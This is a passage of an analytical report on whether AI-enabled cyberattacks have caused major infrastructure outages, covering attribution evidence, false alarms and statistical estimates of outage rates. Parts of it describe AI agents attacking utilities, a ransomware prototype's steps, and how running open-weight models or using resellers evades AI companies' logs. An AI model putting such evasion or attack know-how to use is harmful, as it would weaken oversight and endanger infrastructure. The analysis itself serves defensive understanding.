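One explanation is that attackers can disrupt infrastructure without AI, for example by guessing a default password or physically damaging equipment. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) cites two acts of low-tech physical sabotage against German power infrastructure around the beginning of September. The July attacks on American water systems also fit this explanation.

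Attackers may have used AI even when their method is simple. The agents that the NCSC describes look for ordinary weaknesses such as forgotten keys, and they are cheap enough to use even where a person could manage alone. But if an attack would have worked just as well without AI, then AI did not contribute materially, and the attack isn't an AI disaster however much harm it does.

This explanation is only partial. It can account for minor outages in which nobody found AI, but if simple methods could cut off a million people for a day, someone would probably have done so.

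### How investigators find out whether attackers used AI

Investigators have three main sources of evidence, which differ a lot in quality:

- AI companies' logs, on which Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 campaigns rest, give the best picture of how much of the work AI did.
- Prompts and files from the attackers' own computers, as in Monterrey, usually reach investigators only because an attacker was careless.
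- Traits of the code or the attack, such as an unusual style of programming or a very fast pace, may suggest that AI was involved. They say little about whether it mattered.

A familiar tool can leave recognizable traces too, such as those that the FBI has published for the automated attack tool ARTEX.

Attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, which leaves investigators no company logs to search. If attackers buy access to a company's model through an illegal reseller, the company's logs show the reseller's account and may not show who sent the requests.

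Suppose investigators recognize AI in half of the attacks that use an AI company's own service but in only a tenth of those that use an open-weight model (invented figures). If the open-weight share of attacks rose from 20% to 80%, the share in which investigators recognize AI would fall from 42% to 18%. Known cases would drop by more than half even if attackers used AI as often as before.

The British government appears to have relied on the weakest kind of evidence, at least in public. Burnham cited the "speed and nature" of the activity before saying that the government was confirming AI's role, but his office said only that these suggested it. Ordinary scripts are also fast. If 30% of attacks on governments used AI agents, and 80% of those attacks were unusually fast, compared with 20% of the rest, a fast attack would have a 63% chance of involving agents (0.24/0.38), which is too low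 to confirm AI's role. The government may have better evidence that it hasn't published. It has not said which agency made the assessment.

### Naming the attacker and naming the tool

Official attribution has usually focused on who carried out an attack. Britain and the EU publicly blamed a particular FSB unit for the attack in Poland about seven months after it happened. Polish investigators had suspected that a language model wrote part of one data-wiping program, but SC Media's summary of the official findings does not mention AI.

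Governments have good reasons to focus first on who carried out a cyberattack. They can impose sanctions on an intelligence unit or charge its officers, and whether a programmer or a chatbot wrote the code makes little difference to either. An attribution that doesn't mention AI is therefore weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it.

In the autumn of 2026, Britain, Canada and the European Commission all said that attackers had used AI, but none of them named the attackers, who are usually identified first. One possible reason is that signs of an automated attack can appear within hours, while identifying the attacker takes months. The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) presents the Canadian case as part of a pattern that includes Britain and the United States.

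The NCSC says that AI-enabled attackers exploit old weaknesses. A minister whose department had left one unfixed might also prefer to talk about AI than about the weakness. Nothing public shows that this influenced any of the three statements, but the possibility is a reason to want evidence for them.

Officials now seem willing to mention AI quickly, within four days in the British case, so a major outage caused with AI is less likely to go unrecognized. More importantly, hidden AI use can explain the lack of major outages attributed to AI only if a major outage has happened. The blackout in Caracas is one of the few large candidates since September 2025, and whoever caused it has little reason to publish the tools. However, power came back quickly, so even with proof that AI had helped, the blackout might not count as a serious disaster.

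### False alarms

Mistakes also happen in the other direction. Software writes the entries in the OECD's incident monitor, with a notice that they do not represent the organization's official views. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it might. It classifies the Siemens scripts case as an incident because the activity "has already resulted in harm or disruption".

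NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA wrote that break-ins "could lead to" disruption, safety incidents and damaged equipment, but they reported none of these as having happened. The software's mistake may come from their insistence that this was an active threat and not a theoretical risk, since attackers can be active without having done any harm yet. The entry also lists autonomous vehicles among the affected industries, though transport isn't among the sectors the agencies name.

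The monitor's classification of the Monterrey case is easier to defend. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* counts it as an incident because the attackers stole data, and states that they failed to reach the control systems. But a simple count of incidents at utilities would include both of these entries, although neither describes an outage.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET hadn't seen anyone use it in a real attack, but many people took the discovery as a sign that criminals had begun using it. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, where the team called it Ransomware 3.0.

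The prototype itself worked. According to Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform*, it mapped systems, picked out valuable files, stole or encrypted them and wrote ransom notes, and the researchers tried it on industrial control systems as well as ordinary computers. One complete attack used about 23,000 tokens. Someone who examines such a program can learn what it does, but not necessarily who wrote it or whether it has ever had a victim. (Piracy Monitor makes a mistake of its own by describing the 2025 espionage campaign as an attack on Anthropic's AI by another AI platform. The attackers used Claude to attack other organizations.)

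In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States set off much wider speculation. A Microsoft outage affected millions of users for a day, a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for hours, and banks and the National Security Agency also had trouble. Skinner reports that officials found no evidence that the disruptions as a whole were coordinated or malicious. They blamed the aviation failure on problems during an upgrade of very old equipment.

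Finding no evidence of an attack after a week or two doesn't prove there wasn't one, and members of Congress from both parties asked for more information. A real security incident, involving customer data at JPMorgan Chase, also occurred in the same period. But old equipment breaking during an upgrade is an ordinary explanation. Large outages happen without attackers often enough that some will coincide with a wave of AI-enabled attacks, and people will then suspect a connection.

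### What the silence can show

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, which is a reasonable date to start counting from. About 1.2 years have passed since then. If major AI-enabled outages occur at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt).

| True rate | Chance of none in 1.2 years |
|---|---|
| One every ten years | 89% |
| One every two years | 55% |
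| One a year | 30% |
| Two a year | 9% |
| Three a year | 3% |

The absence of any major outage attributed to AI is therefore good evidence against a rate of several a year, but it barely helps distinguish between lower rates. Someone who thought one every two years and one every ten years were equally likely should now consider the lower rate only 1.6 times as likely as the higher one (0.89/0.55).

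Even the evidence against high rates is weaker than the table suggests. If investigators recognize AI in only half of the outages it helps to cause, there is a 17% chance of no known case at a true rate of three a year. If they recognize every case but attribution takes seven months, as it did for Poland, only outages from roughly the first seven months of the period would be attributed by its end, and the chance of no known case at the same rate is about 16%.

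The rate has also probably not been constant, which is the best argument that too little time has passed. The NCSC dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. If the danger began then, there have been only about three months in which to observe it, and even at a rate of three major outages a year, there would be a 47% chance of seeing none.

A rapidly growing risk may cause no major outages at first. Suppose the rate of major AI-enabled outages was 0.1 a year in September 2025 and has doubled every six months. The chance of seeing none in the 1.2 years since then would be 73%, but if the doubling continued, the chance of at least one in the next 1.2 years would be 80%. The absence of outages so far is almost equally compatible with a rate that stays low, so it doesn't show which future to expect.

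In November the NCSC published a warning from its head, Richard Horne, under the headline that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). That period ends in late 2028, so the lack of a major outage so far is no evidence against him. He could also be right without one, since an attack needn't cause a major outage.

The estimated rate of major AI-enabled outages depends more on how the DWP attack is classified than on the months without an attributed outage. If the attack counts, there has been one event in 1.2 years instead of none, which implies a rate of about 0.8 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 4.6. The evidence would then favor a rate of one every two years over one every ten by a factor of about three, whereas with no events it favors the lower rate.
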